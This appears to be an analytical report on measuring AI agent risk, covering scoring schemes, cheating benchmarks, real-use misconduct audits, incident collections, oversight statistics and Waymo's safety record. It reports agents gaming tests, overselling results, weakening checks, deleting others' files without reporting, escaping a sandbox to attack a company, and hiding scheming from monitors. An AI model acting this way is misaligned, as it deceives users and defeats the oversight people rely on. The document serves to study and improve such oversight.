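People measure the risk from AI agents in four main ways: scoring an agent's design, testing agents in constructed situations, counting failures in real use, and collecting incident reports. Each method covers only part of the expected-harm formula, so figures from different methods are rarely comparable. Oversight needs separate measures, because a count of failures does not show how many a reviewer would have stopped.

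### Scoring formulas

A scoring formula turns a description of an agent into a number. This helps a company decide, before deploying an agent, how closely to supervise it.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a version of the expected-harm formula for a single decision:

**expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × severity**

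The middle factor depends on how automated the system is. To find the level of automation, they score three features from 0 to 1:

- decision authority, which is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides
- difficulty of override, which is higher when people have less power to stop or reverse a decision
- slowness of detection, which is higher when people take longer to notice a failure

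The level of automation is the highest of these scores. Srivastava and Sah chose the maximum because one weakness can be enough to allow a failure, but they mention the average and the product as alternatives.

Suppose the refund agent pays refunds without approval, so it scores 1 for decision authority. It scores 0.2 for override because the manager can cancel most payments, and 0.6 for detection because the manager reads the log only once a day.

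| Way of combining the scores | Level of automation |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.12 |

Taking the maximum of the scores gives 1 to any system that decides for itself, so the shop could remove the cancel button and stop reading the log without changing the result. Multiplying the scores can understate risk, because a perfect override, scored 0, brings the product to 0 even if nobody ever notices that there is something to override.

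Converting the level of automation into a chance of harm requires another judgement. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update reactivated old code. They rate the firm's automation at 0.9, although its software placed orders without a human decision, which scores 1 under their rule. They also use 0.9 as the chance that a failure causes harm. For a hypothetical Knight Capital with better oversight, they rate automation at 0.3 but set the chance of harm at 0.15.

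These numbers are plausible, but the formula does not produce them. The estimate that better oversight would have cut the loss by 83 percent therefore depends on the assumed 0.15. Srivastava and Sah say researchers still need to measure from real data how steeply the chance of harm rises with automation. They expect this to differ between fields, with a steeper rise for surgical robots, for example, than for software that recommends articles.

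*Recursive Governance*, which is aimed at financial institutions, rates three other features of an agent: impact, autonomy and tool complexity. Impact runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one that advises an important decision-maker scores 5, and one that can change a trading system without confirmation scores 10. Autonomy runs from 1 to 5, and an agent whose logs a person reviews daily scores 3. Tool complexity is the sum of the tools' weights, which depend on which of four severity classes each tool belongs to. The sum has a fixed cap, so an agent cannot get a dangerously high score just by having dozens of harmless tools.

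The refund agent might score 8 out of 10 for impact, 3 out of 5 for autonomy and 4 out of 10 for its tools, or 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 as shares of the maximum. The paper has its own formula for combining the scores, but simple weighted averages are enough to show how much the weights matter.

| Weight on impact, autonomy and tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.72 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.48 |

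If the top risk tier began at 0.7, the choice of weights would determine whether the refund agent belonged in it. *Recursive Governance* requires a top-tier agent to pass tests that include prompt injection, and to supply at least 500 samples of its written reasoning, before deployment. An agent in the lowest tier needs only checks on its outputs.

The impact score could also be biased, because the head of the business line that owns the agent assigns it and may prefer a low one, although the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. Neither scheme measures how many actions the agent takes, and Kandikatla and Radeljić's ratings do not either.

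*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes assessing an agent by its code instead of relying on its owner's ratings. The method scores the code that connects the model to its tools on how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight the code allows. This avoids the expense of running the agent and the accidents it might cause. However, the code can show only that an approval step exists, and it would be the same whether a doctor approves 50 denials in ten seconds or reads every file.

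### Rates in constructed tests

In a constructed test, researchers put many agents in the same situation and count how often each one misbehaves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often AI agents cheat, which includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

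Figures like these are useful for comparing models because every model attempts the same tasks. They are less useful for predicting how often a model will cheat in actual use, because the score is an average over the 25 scenarios and counts each one equally, however common it is in practice. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats 4 percent of the time in all of them. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

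The scores also depend a lot on chance because there are few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which shows how consistently a model behaves in that situation but not how it would behave in a new one. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

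A rate also depends on what the researcher divides by. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1 percent of the successful runs, or about 15 percent of all runs without the warning. The share of successful runs is more useful for deciding whether to believe a success, and the share of all runs is more useful for estimating how often a false one will occur.

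Earlier audits of such tasks had found much less cheating, one in 0.3 percent of logs and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Those audits used other methods, so the difference does not show that models had become less honest. The strictest instructions given to the models, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more when given a warning.

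Human inspectors and AI judges both miss some cheating by AI agents. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore builds ways to cheat into a set of coding tasks, so that a program can automatically detect whether an agent has used one. This makes counts of the planted cheats more reliable, but an agent could still invent another that the program does not check for.

Cheating can distort measures of ability too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every capability evaluation the institute examined. A model that finds the answer somewhere it was not meant to look may seem able to do a task it cannot do. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, which would make the measured rate of misconduct too low.

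### Rates in real use

Counting failures in ordinary sessions largely avoids the problem of agents recognising that they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to search about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misconduct. One was overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. For example, one agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting a test it had failed to convert. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

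Cases counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product. Some sessions came from the public collection SWE-chat, and the rest from Zhang's own organisation, the AI research lab Transluce.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

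The study's headline figure of around 2 percent for each behaviour comes from the public sessions alone. Across both groups combined, the rate for each behaviour is about 1.1 percent. The groups differed in their users and tasks, so the table does not explain why Transluce's own agents had much lower rates.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about code review. An agent can only evade checks that exist, so a user who never asks for review will have no evasion cases on this measure. More oversight can therefore raise the measured rate of misconduct even if the agent behaves no worse.

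Zhang's method probably misses some severe cases. The judge rated a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and a second AI model then generated arguments against each severe finding. These steps guard against false accusations, but no similar step checked for severe cases the judge had missed. Lies by omission were especially hard to find, because the judge had to check the whole session for something the agent had not done.

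OpenAI's monitoring system examined tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to IT Brief Australia. No real run triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 runs triggered a moderate alert, and many of those were OpenAI's own tests.

If the total was 20 million, moderate alerts occurred in one run in 20,000. It would be misleading to compare this with the rate of severe monitor evasion in the SWE-chat sessions, which was about 400 times higher, because OpenAI set its own alert levels, the two studies looked for different things, and one long session may contain several runs. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is some reassurance that the monitor catches misconduct an employee would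 notice, but it is little evidence that it catches misconduct an agent hides well.

### Incident collections

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

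Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model then ranks the incidents within each tier, using how hard the same actions would have been for a person to rank overreach, and how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably to rank deception.

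Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

That conclusion holds for the listed incidents, but an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would probably not have been listed. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

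The list's contents also depend on its sources. METR picked 18 incidents from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting among more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes about its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it discloses. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary use.

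Larger collections have the same weakness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified reports that users posted on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 3.4 percent of the reports as severe and about 79 percent as negligible or minor.

These are shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident. Reports could double because agents got worse, because twice as many people used them, or because complaining about them became popular. A collection of reports is more useful for discovering what can go wrong. One well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible, and researchers can then build a test to measure how often it happens.

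### What zero events prove

An AI system can still pose some risk even if its record shows no serious events. That risk could be larger if the record is short or if the monitor would have missed many such events.

As before, if each of *N* independent runs has a chance *q* of a serious event, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *q*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *q* that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

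(1 − *q*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *N* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *q* is tiny, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, and so:

**upper limit for *q* ≈ 3/*N***

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the monitor notices every event. If the monitor catches only a share *d* of them, the chance of a detected event in each run is *q* × *d*, and the limit becomes:

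**upper limit for *q* ≈ 3/(*N* × *d*)**

Ten million clean runs give these limits:

| Share of events the monitor catches | Upper limit per million runs | Equivalent in ten million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (*d* = 1) | 0.3 | 3 events |
| 10% (*d* = 0.1) | 3 | 30 events |

The second row allows for 30 serious events even though the record shows none, because a monitor that misses nine events in ten would miss all 30 about 4 percent of the time. The true number could be zero. The limit is only the most events there could have been without making the clean record very unlikely.

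At a billion runs a year, the limits in the table would allow 300 serious events a year with the perfect monitor and 3,000 with the weak one.

OpenAI's monitoring covered at least ten million runs, but its detection rate, *d*, is unknown for a model that hides its scheming. OpenAI could estimate *d* by inserting artificial cases, though a real scheming model might be harder to catch than any case it could invent. If the monitor could not detect such a model, *d* would be zero, and no number of clean runs would set a limit on how often the model schemes.

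The rule also works only if future runs resemble past ones. In July 2026, after the period that OpenAI's figures cover, its agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Earlier coding runs with older models gave little indication of what large groups of agents would do in that test.

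Evaluators usually cannot observe enough runs to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently rare. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in a billion runs would take 3 billion runs with no detected event if the monitor catches every event, or 30 billion if it catches a tenth of them. Even then, the result would apply only to similar systems in similar conditions. The method works well for wrong refunds, because they happen often enough for a shop to count them.

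### Catch rates, false alarms and overrides

The quality of the monitor therefore affects what any count of failures means. A reviewer or automated check has a catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions it stops, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it stops. Two other useful measures are the override rate, which is the share of all actions it stops or changes, and the time to intervene, which is the time from the start of a harmful action until someone stops it.

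Suppose a clerk reviews 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. She stops 80 of the wrong ones and 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. Her catch rate is 80 percent, her false alarm rate is 1 percent and her override rate is about 1.8 percent.

The override rate is easier to measure than the catch rate or the false alarm rate, because the software can log every refund the reviewer stops. Measuring the other two also requires knowing which refunds were wrong, including the ones nobody questioned.

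A low override rate is as hard to interpret as the high approval rate of Claude Code's users. In both shops below, the reviewer stops 1 percent of refunds and raises no false alarms.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refunds | 100 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Refunds stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 0 | 900 |

How often reviewers override an AI system does not, by itself, show how good the system or its reviewers are. A good system with a careful reviewer can have the same override rate as a bad system with an inattentive one. A higher rate could come from a worse system, a more alert reviewer or a reviewer who intervenes too often.

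### What planted errors reveal

Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would reveal the difference between the two shops. If each manager planted 100 wrong refunds, with a safeguard to prevent the shop from paying them, shop A's reviewer would stop all 100 and shop B's would stop about 10. Anthropic used the same method to measure how often its 1,053 testers stopped dangerous commands.

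Planted errors can also be used to estimate how often the system is wrong. If there are no false alarms, the override rate on ordinary refunds equals the share that are wrong multiplied by the catch rate. Shop B's manager can therefore divide the 1 percent override rate by the 10 percent catch rate to find that about 10 percent of the system's refunds are wrong. The manager could measure the false alarm rate in the same way by planting refunds known to be correct.

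Testing a reviewer with 100 planted errors still leaves some uncertainty about the true catch rate. If the reviewer catches 10, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. The rule of three also applies to reviewers, so one who catches all 100 might still miss up to about 3 percent of similar errors. That is probably good enough for reviewing a shop's refunds, but it may not be for approving irreversible payments of $1 million.

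The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Almost any reviewer would notice a $90,000 refund for a pair of socks, so catching it wouldn't show that they were attentive. Planting too many errors can also mislead, because people pay more attention when they find mistakes regularly. If a manager added 100 errors to a single day's work, reviewers might be more alert that day than usual, so it would be better to plant one a day for 100 days.

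### Time to intervene

A reviewer who notices every problem can still act too late. Knight Capital's staff stopped the faulty software after 45 minutes, but by then it had lost $440 million, an average of almost $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, stopping it after 5 minutes would have reduced the total to about $49 million.

The time to intervene covers noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the system to stop. Measuring these stages separately shows which one causes the most delay. If a manager takes an hour to notice a fault and ten seconds to stop the agent, a faster stop button will barely shorten the total.

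Average intervention time can hide the delays that do the most damage. If nine interventions take one minute each and a tenth takes an hour, the average is just under seven minutes, but most of the harm may come from the tenth. For irreversible actions, the average matters less than whether the person can intervene before the action is complete.

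## Does greater autonomy bring more harm?

Giving an AI system more autonomy usually removes a human check, so harm rises unless the system also makes fewer harmful errors. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether systems are becoming reliable faster than people are giving up control.

The more harmful actions a human reviewer catches, the more a system must improve to keep harm from rising when the reviewer is removed. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions, removing her lets through ten times as many, so the system's rate of harmful actions must fall to a tenth of what it was. If she catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate needs to fall by only 13.6 percent. People who think human oversight catches little therefore have less reason to object when a company removes it.

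This calculation holds the number of actions and their severity fixed. In practice, people also give autonomous agents longer tasks, in which even a low error rate leads to more errors.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing the task is about 50 percent for 69 steps, 37 percent for 100 steps (0.99^100), and 13 percent for 200 steps. To complete 100 steps 99 percent of the time, the agent would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable at each step. The chance that a series of actions all avoid a harmful event is calculated the same way, if the risks are independent.

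Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task by how long a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent was equally likely to fail in each of those minutes. This assumption roughly fitted agents' results on 170 software and research tasks that METR had assembled. It implies that every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

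An agent with a constant failure rate that succeeds on half of tasks lasting about an hour would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, came fairly close to this pattern, with 50 percent success at 59 minutes and 80 percent at 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length at which models succeeded 50 percent of the time was four to six times the length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time, while a constant failure rate predicts a ratio of about three.

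Agents can now do much longer tasks. At the time of Ord's essay, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was doubling about every seven months, which in his model means the failure rate per unit of task length was halving. If people lengthened the tasks they delegated at the same pace, the share of runs that failed would stay the same. If they lengthened them faster, a larger share would fail even though the agents were improving.

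However, a failed task is often harmless. An agent that makes one error per 100 steps fails 63 percent of 100-step tasks, but if one error in a thousand causes serious damage, such damage occurs in only about one task in a thousand.

### Recovery and dependence between steps

The 37 percent figure changes a lot if agents can correct themselves or if one step affects another.

| Assumption | Chance of completing 100 steps |
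|---|---|
| Each step is 99% reliable and independent | 37% |
| The agent also repairs half of its errors | 61% |
| The agent also repairs 90% of its errors | 90% |
| The agent never fails on half of tasks and fails at 2% of steps on the rest | 57% |
| Each step after the 50th is only 98% reliable | 22% |

Ord took the good fit of his model as a sign that agents in early 2025 recovered poorly from mistakes. After reading records of failed runs, METR's researchers thought newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, but still struggled without clear feedback. Recovery improves an agent's success rate more than its safety, because an agent can rewrite a bad line of code but may not be able to get back a payment it has sent.

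In the fourth row of the table, success is higher than 37 percent because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. Real agents show some of this pattern. When METR ran agents several times on the same task, 83 percent of the sets of runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. This finding by Nguyen and Fithian, reported in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), implies that retrying a task helps less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest.

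A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make agents seem to become more careful as they work. In the fourth row, the failure rate per step starts at 1 percent and falls to about 0.2 percent by step 100. It falls because most runs on hard tasks have already failed and the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones, not because the agent has improved.

In 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. But Zhao proved that the usual success curves cannot establish this, because failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce the same curve.

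Zhao also tested the question directly by giving two open models the same first steps, once in a short task and once in a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those shared steps when the task was longer. The main cause seemed to be that the models had to read longer lists. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that compounding an agent's reliability on short tasks could overestimate its performance on long ones.

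*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the failure rate rises during long tasks. It gives an average reliability of 61 percent per step and projects 24 percent success over 100 steps. These figures need careful reading, because an agent with 61 percent reliability at every step would complete only about 2 percent of eight-step tasks. A single constant rate therefore cannot explain the projection.

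### How people use agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined which tasks people hand over to AI agents, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The calls came from products that other companies had built on Anthropic's model, Claude.

Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic did not define the points in between and relied on Claude's general judgement, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring the risk of any single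 action. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

| Cluster of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
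| Adding disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Autonomy and risk therefore vary separately, as one would expect if autonomy is a design decision. Few clusters scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of those that did, including the backdoors, were safety tests and not real attacks.

About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have some human involvement. That is probably too high, because when Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample alone.

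People were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also assign more of the complex tasks.

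### Approving less and interrupting more

The same study followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar period, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent to around 9. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.)

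Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the higher rate could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Neither figure measures how often an interruption prevented harm.

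Interruptions also cover far fewer actions than approvals do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user message led to about ten actions on average. At that rate, interrupting 9 percent of turns means one interruption for roughly every 110 actions. That may be enough if users step in at the right moments, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they do.

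Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. An agent that reliably detects its own uncertainty could make up for some lost supervision, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

Some evidence suggests that reliability kept pace with autonomy, at least inside Anthropic. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and an agent can complete a task while also causing harm, such as leaking a password.

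Among all users, roughly the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so most people were not giving up control nearly as fast as the most ambitious users.

### What single tool calls leave out

Anthropic could not link calls from other companies' products into sessions. If an agent opened a customer list, compressed it and uploaded it to an outside server, each call might look routine, and only the sequence would reveal a leak. For the same reason, Anthropic could not see errors that build on one another, although they are central to the argument that autonomy is dangerous.

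The averages can also hide rare, serious actions. Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, which could have excluded unusual and dangerous uses.

A risk score estimates how much harm an action could do, not whether it did any. Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades were real, or whether a person later reviewed its work in another system. If people grant autonomy mainly for safe tasks, autonomous agents will have low risk scores even if autonomy makes a given task more dangerous.

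Simply comparing results would have a similar problem. In the larger study of coding sessions, each message from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about twelve for an expert. Novices' sessions reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users of intermediate or greater expertise. The agent did more per message in the sessions that tended to go well, but the user's knowledge probably explains much of the difference.

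### Driverless cars

Data on road vehicles, unlike the agent studies, include both a count of actual harm and a measure of how much people use the system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
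|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes the human rates from police records in the same cities and adjusts them for the areas where its cars drive most. It counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. Without this increase, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

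Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, the true average could by chance be as high as about 9, which would still be around 85 percent below the human rate. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report.

Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where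 the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher.

The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so these studies do not show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. They also cover only Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so the researchers could not calculate those companies' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

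Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found that Waymo vehicles had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Waymo has a good record on city streets but has had repeated problems on freeways, which its comparisons with human drivers exclude. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026, and in June it issued a recall because they had driven into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. It later resumed freeway trips, but on 11 November California barred it from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of its cars had entered a closed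 construction area near Burlingame. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

### Cars that need constant supervision

Many ordinary cars have driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. These cars have less autonomy and more human oversight than Waymo's, so they would be safer if risk simply rose with autonomy.

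Such a rule would miss two familiar problems of human oversight, fading attention and too much trust in the technology, which IIHS also finds in these cars. These problems can be fatal even when the supervisor is paid, as Uber's 2018 test crash showed.

Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 percent of them. One error per million miles then goes uncaught. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, but drivers pay less attention and catch only 90 percent of errors, the uncaught rate is still one per million miles.

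That example shows how supervised systems could fail to become safer, but it does not show that they are more dangerous than driverless ones. The institute's warning is about driver behavior and gives no crash rate per mile for assisted driving. Its study of Waymo does not settle the question either. It counted 64 driverless crashes and 25 in which a person was supervising the automation, but the second count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven under supervision.

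A fair comparison would also need similar roads and drivers. People often use driver assistance on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile than on city streets but tend to happen at higher speeds. Comparing the raw crash rates of assisted cars and city taxis would therefore confuse the effect of supervision with that of the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

Even Waymo's driverless cars rely on people in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. That day, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting in the road.

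During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials citing the company's data (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

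A company can have plenty of remote operators for a normal day and still fall behind within minutes when many cars need help for the same reason. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose all 70 were on duty and each request took a minute, so that they could handle 70 requests a minute. If every car asked for help once every two hours, only 25 requests would arrive each minute. But if 1,000 cars at traffic lights that had gone out each asked every five minutes, those cars would send 200 requests a minute, and at first the queue would grow by at least 130 a minute.

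Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so clearing a junction could require moving them in a particular order. That is hard for remote staff who handle each car separately.

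Waymo responded by giving its cars more autonomy. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for human confirmation. During the earlier power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, without incident according to the company. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to about one incident in 2,300 crossings, so it does not prove that removing the confirmation step is safe. But the power cut did show that requiring confirmation caused problems, including for people waiting for an ambulance.

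Stalled cars also became a problem again. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, the city's mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). California still allows driverless cars, but it now also requires companies to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

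### When harm can fall as autonomy rises

Waymo's record is strong evidence that harm can fall when a machine takes over from people, but driving passengers around a mapped city suits automation unusually well. The job is narrow, and mistakes such as hard braking or a collision are usually obvious at once. Waymo also expanded slowly, so it could find many faults while few cars were on the road. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to IIHS.

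Autonomy can be safe even when some mistakes, such as a car crash, cannot be undone. But a single crash can hurt only a limited number of people, and a self-driving car that cannot handle a situation can usually limit the danger by stopping. The power cut was serious partly because stopping could itself cause harm.

General agents meet these conditions only for some of their work. A coding agent that edits files under version control can run tests within seconds, and its user can reverse a bad change. This may explain why software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study. If the same agent can also change a live database, a test may fail only after the damage is done. Outside software, feedback is often slower and checking takes more expertise. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years, and the agent could draft thousands more in that time.

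A general agent is also harder to test over a long period, because developers often replace the underlying model within months and users keep giving the agent new kinds of work. The freeway incidents suggest that even a long record on one task may not predict how a system will do on a closely related one. One agent's record also doesn't predict another's, since cheating rates varied widely between models in Gray Swan's tests. Extending an agent's autonomy one task at a time would therefore be safer than granting it for every task because the agent has done well at coding.

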